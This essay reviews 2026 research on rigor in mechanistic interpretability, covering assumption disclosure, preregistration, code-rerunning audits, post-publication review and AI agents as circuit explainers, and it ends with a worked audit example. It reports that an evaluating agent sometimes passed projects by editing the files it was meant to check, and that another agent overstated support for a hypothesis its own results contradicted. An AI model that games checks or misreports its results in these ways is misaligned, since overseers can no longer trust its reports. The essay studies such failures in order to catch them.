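It is easier to blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction if nobody wrote the assumptions down beforehand. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to borrow a habit from econometrics. There, a paper that claims a cause also states its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data would point to this cause and not another. In May 2026 they proposed five requirements for papers that use causal language:

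1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, name the strategy for identifying it, such as activation patching under certain assumptions.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
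5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

The fourth requirement matters most for repairs. A researcher who only lists ten assumptions has ten ready-made excuses, but she can't use them as freely once she has said what evidence would count against each one.

Lin and Liu apply their rules to the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues discovered. Under these rules, the discoverers would have stated their assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer, that patching doesn't switch on a parallel circuit, and that the gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. The backup heads contradict the second assumption, so any reader with this list could have seen which assumption the failed ablation had overturned. But Lin and Liu are too hard on the paper when they complain that it never dealt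 with parallel circuits, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported both the failed ablation and the backup heads.

To see how common disclosure is, Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, and three included some sensitivity analysis. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more partly did so. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

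One person coded these ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately. They also had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. This second result is much weaker than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The coders agreed on how fully the assumptions were disclosed for only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but their case would also have been strengthened if the coders had agreed that the papers disclosed nothing.

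Their proposal doesn't depend on the exact counts. They cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is evidence against the assumption that an SAE recovers the network's own dictionary. Because earlier SAE papers never stated that assumption, their defenders could say afterwards that they hadn't relied on it.

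Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and needs no theory of causation. Lin and Liu reply that such researchers can describe their results without causal language. They also concede that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions are substantive.

### A locked test that failed

Preregistration dates a prediction, so readers can tell whether the researcher based her hypothesis on the outcome. A full plan also fixes the method and the criterion for success.

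In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model that picks one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. Sion gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-it descriptions of small mazes, and the model answered A or B. Sion recorded the model's activations just before each answer and used a probe to identify the second stop on the rejected path from six candidates. The mazes came in pairs that differed in the rejected path, and the probe scored only if it got both right. Guessing would get both right about 2.8% of the time.

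Sion made 4,800 mazes for developing the probe and held back another 4,800. Before looking at the second set, Sion fixed the probe, the criterion for success and a minimum sample of 180 pairs. The probe had to beat four other predictors, one of which used no activations, only the model's answer and seven features of the text.

On the development mazes, the probe got only 3.0% of pairs right, while the rival that used the text and the answer got 15.6%. Sion still kept the criterion unchanged and ran the locked test once. On its 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0% and that rival 19.5%. The probe beat only one of its four rivals, so the hypothesis failed. Sion couldn't attribute the failure to a small sample, because 293 pairs was well above the minimum.

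Saving the hypothesis would have been easy at this point. Further analysis of the development mazes showed that the probe couldn't recognise even the stops that the prompt named outright, which was independent evidence that the probe was faulty. An improved probe then got about 69% of pairs right, and a paper that reported only this probe would have looked like a success.

Sion found another explanation for the high score. Each maze had just two stops at that depth, one on each path, so a program could identify the one on the chosen path and pick the other. A control that did this got 82% of pairs right, so the improved probe's score was not evidence that the model represented the rejected path.

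Sion redesigned the mazes to rule out this shortcut. The probe passed its checks, including one on the chosen path. But on the rejected path, it was right only 52.1% of the time in the best-controlled condition, where chance is 50%. It reached 70.3% in another condition, but there the candidates' own activations could also have helped.

Sion labelled all these later analyses exploratory and didn't reuse the locked mazes, because anyone designing a new probe would already know how the old one had failed on them. Sion also didn't prepare a new locked test, which would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the data suggested. These probes didn't find a representation of the rejected path in Gemma, but it may still have one.

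Preregistration allows changes of plan. The redesigned experiment at first counted a pair as a success if the probe got both mazes right, on the assumption that a guesser would do this a quarter of the time. But the right answer switches between the two mazes, so a guesser who always switches gets both right half the time. Sion found this in a simulation and changed the rule before collecting the data. An outsider can accept such a change because its date shows that the results didn't prompt it.

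Outsiders have to trust that nobody opened the data. Sion acknowledges that the lock was a procedure and wouldn't have stopped an administrator from looking. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the plan in advance would let outsiders check that the plan hadn't changed, but not that the data had stayed unopened.

### Thresholds that can't be missed

Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't help much if the researcher can still change what it measures. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer, 104,448-parameter transformer that had learned to process strings of brackets. The explanation had to reproduce the network's outputs and match its weights. It also had to predict the effects of patching and of ablating each component, with a correlation above 0.99 in both cases.

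The explanation missed the first threshold, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed them. He had built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. His planned method for predicting the effects of patching did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. He replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors.

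Because McCann reports all this, readers can see that only one of the four was a real test and that the explanation narrowly failed it. Reporting only that it passed three tests out of four would have been accurate but very misleading.

McCann's comparisons between separately trained networks were better tests. Predictions from one network correlated with measurements from another at only 0.52 to 0.69, which missed the threshold. He then proposed that the networks hold the same features in rotated coordinates. This proposal led to a successful prediction: after he corrected for the rotation, an SAE trained on one network worked nearly as well on another, both in the bracket networks and in nine copies of Pythia-70m. These networks are small, however. Even Pythia-70m has only 70 million parameters, and McCann says the proposal still needs to be tested on models with more than 10 billion.

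### Room to explore

Nanda found the "mine" and "theirs" features by looking through Othello-GPT's neurons, so he could hardly have preregistered the idea. Researchers might make fewer such discoveries if they had to file a plan before every experiment. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, consider a similar objection, that standards would stifle creativity. They agree that free exploration was right for the field's early years, but answer that standards should be minimal and that researchers should drop any that nobody can justify.

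A better reply is that preregistration limits only what researchers may call a prediction. Sion explored freely after the locked test and found a flaw in the maze design that the original plan had missed. Researchers who explore first need fresh data for the eventual test. Such data are often cheap in interpretability, and Sion's whole project cost about four dollars in cloud computing. The objection is stronger when someone is investigating a single real incident and can't produce another to test her explanation on.

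### Running the code

A preregistered plan doesn't prove that the researchers followed it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) therefore evaluate research by running its code as well as reading the report. The AI agents in their system, MechEvalAgent, compare the plan with the code and the conclusions with the results. One agent repeats the experiments without access to the report, so it can't copy the published numbers, and a separate agent compares the outcomes. The system also checks whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

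Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had found, and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code.

In one project, about how a model predicts acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 for the proposed circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The full data gave a higher correlation, so nobody had picked examples to improve the result, but people who read only the report couldn't have known that. In another project, an AI agent repeated the work on indirect object identification and concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But its circuit had retained −4.2%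 of the model's performance, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher on average. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had remembered the published conclusion.

Checking the code can also clear a researcher of suspicion. One project's program switched to a larger version of GPT-2 only if the first model failed to load. Human judges criticised the project for switching without justification, which might look like trying different models to get a better result.

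Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a missing software package was enough to fail one. MechEvalAgent also ran three times on each project and recorded a failure if any run found one, which raises its failure count. Each project had only one human judge, who was one of the paper's own authors. In early trials, the evaluating agent sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was supposed to check.

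Running the code also reveals nothing about experiments that the researchers deleted before sharing it. To learn about those, an outsider needs the project's history, including the versions that didn't work.

### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after a paper is published. One reason they give is that two conflicting explanations of the card-shuffling networks both passed peer review. They also point out that useful criticism often appears in forum comments, where later readers miss it. In one comment, a researcher retested the indirect object identification circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original effect.

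Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people attach replications, failed experiments and partial results to specific claims. The platform would also map the assumptions behind each claim. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following a claim that depended on it would receive a warning. For example, the discovery of self-repair could have triggered a warning on every claim that an attention head doesn't matter because ablating it did little damage. They also want automated tools to help auditors check whether a hypothesis came before or after the data.

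The platform is only a proposal so far, and it would need many active users. Lan and colleagues admit that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige, so they suggest public profiles that credit people for reviews and replications. They would also let an AI system estimate how well supported each claim is, but want people to make the final judgement.

Researchers can keep part of such a record without a new platform. *LatentLens* (2026), a paper on how language models represent images, links to its peer reviews in an appendix and describes what changed afterwards. One reviewer asked how anyone could know that the method's interpretations reflect what influences the model's behaviour, and the reply in the appendix is "we don't." Anyone who later claims that the method shows this will have to explain what new evidence supports the claim.

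### AI agents as explainers

AI agents can now propose explanations and test them, so they could also help with audits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that it can be misleading to evaluate such an agent by whether it reaches the same conclusions as human experts.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of six circuits from published studies and had to work out what each component does. It ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls per component on average, and its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. A simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well.

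Claude may have known some of the answers already. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect object identification circuit without giving it any data, it listed specific attention heads and their functions. During the analysis, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task and mostly hadn't used the published terms. To see how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it wasn't working from memory alone. At lower levels the noise made little difference, either because Claude could still see the pattern or because it remembered the answer.

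The published explanations weren't always right either. Researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention only 42% of the time across 150 ordinary texts. An agent that repeats the published label would score better than one that notices the problem. So an auditor can't treat an agent's agreement with a famous paper as an independent replication.

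Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the experts' groupings of heads were clearly better than random ones, and the agent's were usually in between. The check can show whether heads belong together, but not whether the description of their job is right.

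Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memory by using 84 small circuits that other researchers built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times per component.

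They ran the agent with four different language models. The best result for identifying a component's general role was 79%, and the best for working out the whole circuit's task was 83%. In a sample that people checked by hand, the three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. The trouble came later:

| Model | Quality of test plans (out of 2) | Code that ran without errors | Tasks identified |
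|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% |

GPT-5.4 planned the best tests but often couldn't run them, while Claude wrote working code but planned weaker tests. One agent claimed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but the experiment it planned didn't check the part about earlier words. An agent that used up its three attempts kept the latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, which a reader who didn't see the log could easily mistake for a confirmed one.

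Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without their prescribed steps. It identified the tasks just as often, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without ever loading the network. It could therefore give a correct answer without testing whether that answer explained the network.

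Automatic revision makes it important to count attempts. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system that proposes a hypothesis, runs experiments and has another agent check whether the conclusion is reliable. If the conclusion fails, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment until a conclusion passes or the revision budget runs out. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing the check. If the system tries five false hypotheses and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The system keeps its revision history in files, so an auditor with access to them could count the attempts.

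### An audit in seven steps

Suppose a company publishes a paper about a model that translates English letters into German. German has a formal word for "you", "Sie", and a familiar one, "du". According to the paper, SAE latent 88 detects titles such as "Dr" and makes the model choose "Sie". An auditor with access to the project's log and code could proceed as follows:

1. **Find the original claim in its earliest dated wording.** The first entry in the log, from March, says that latent 88 detects letters to strangers. It doesn't mention titles.
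2. **Identify the anomaly.** If the March claim were right, ablating the latent should turn most cases of "Sie" into "du". In April, the researchers tried this on 200 letters to strangers, all of which the intact model had translated with "Sie". After the ablation, 170 still had "Sie".
3. **Describe the change and what prompted it.** Of the 30 letters that switched to "du", 28 contained a title, compared with 5 of the other 170. The researchers therefore replaced "strangers" with "titles". Since these 200 letters suggested the new claim, they can't also confirm it.
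4. **Write down what the new claim forbids that the old one allowed.** Latent 88 may no longer stay inactive in a letter to a close friend that begins "Dear Dr Weber, you old rascal". Under the March claim, it should have stayed inactive there. If the auditor can't find anything to write at this step, the change only protects the claim.
5. **Check the test.** In May, the researchers wrote 100 letters to friends with titles. Before running them, they filed two conditions: ablating latent 88 had to remove at least half of the cases of "Sie", and ablating other latents that were equally active could remove no more than a tenth. The second condition guards against the possibility that any disturbance makes the model switch to "du". The log contains no earlier experiment on letters of this kind.
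6. **Record the result and rerun it.** The intact model used "Sie" in 62 of the 100 letters. This fell to 11 when the researchers ablated latent 88, and to 59 on average when they ablated the other latents. The auditor runs the code and gets the same numbers.
7. **Count the earlier repairs, including changes of method.** There were two, and the paper mentions neither. The researchers first blamed the ablation, which had replaced the latent's activation with its average, but setting it to zero still left 168 of the original letters with "Sie". They then named latent 301 as a backup, but removing both latents left 165.

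The claim about titles is a genuine finding. If a false claim had a 5% chance of passing each test, three attempts would raise the chance of at least one pass to about 14%, so a narrow pass would be less convincing than it looked. But the ablation removed 51 of 62 cases when 31 would have been enough, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The auditor should still ask the company to report the March claim and the two failed repairs. Otherwise, someone who has heard that latent 88 has to do with strangers might use it to find letters to strangers, and would miss most of those without a title. If the company had kept no log, the auditor couldn't count the repairs, but she could still write her own letters to friends with titles and run the ablation herself.
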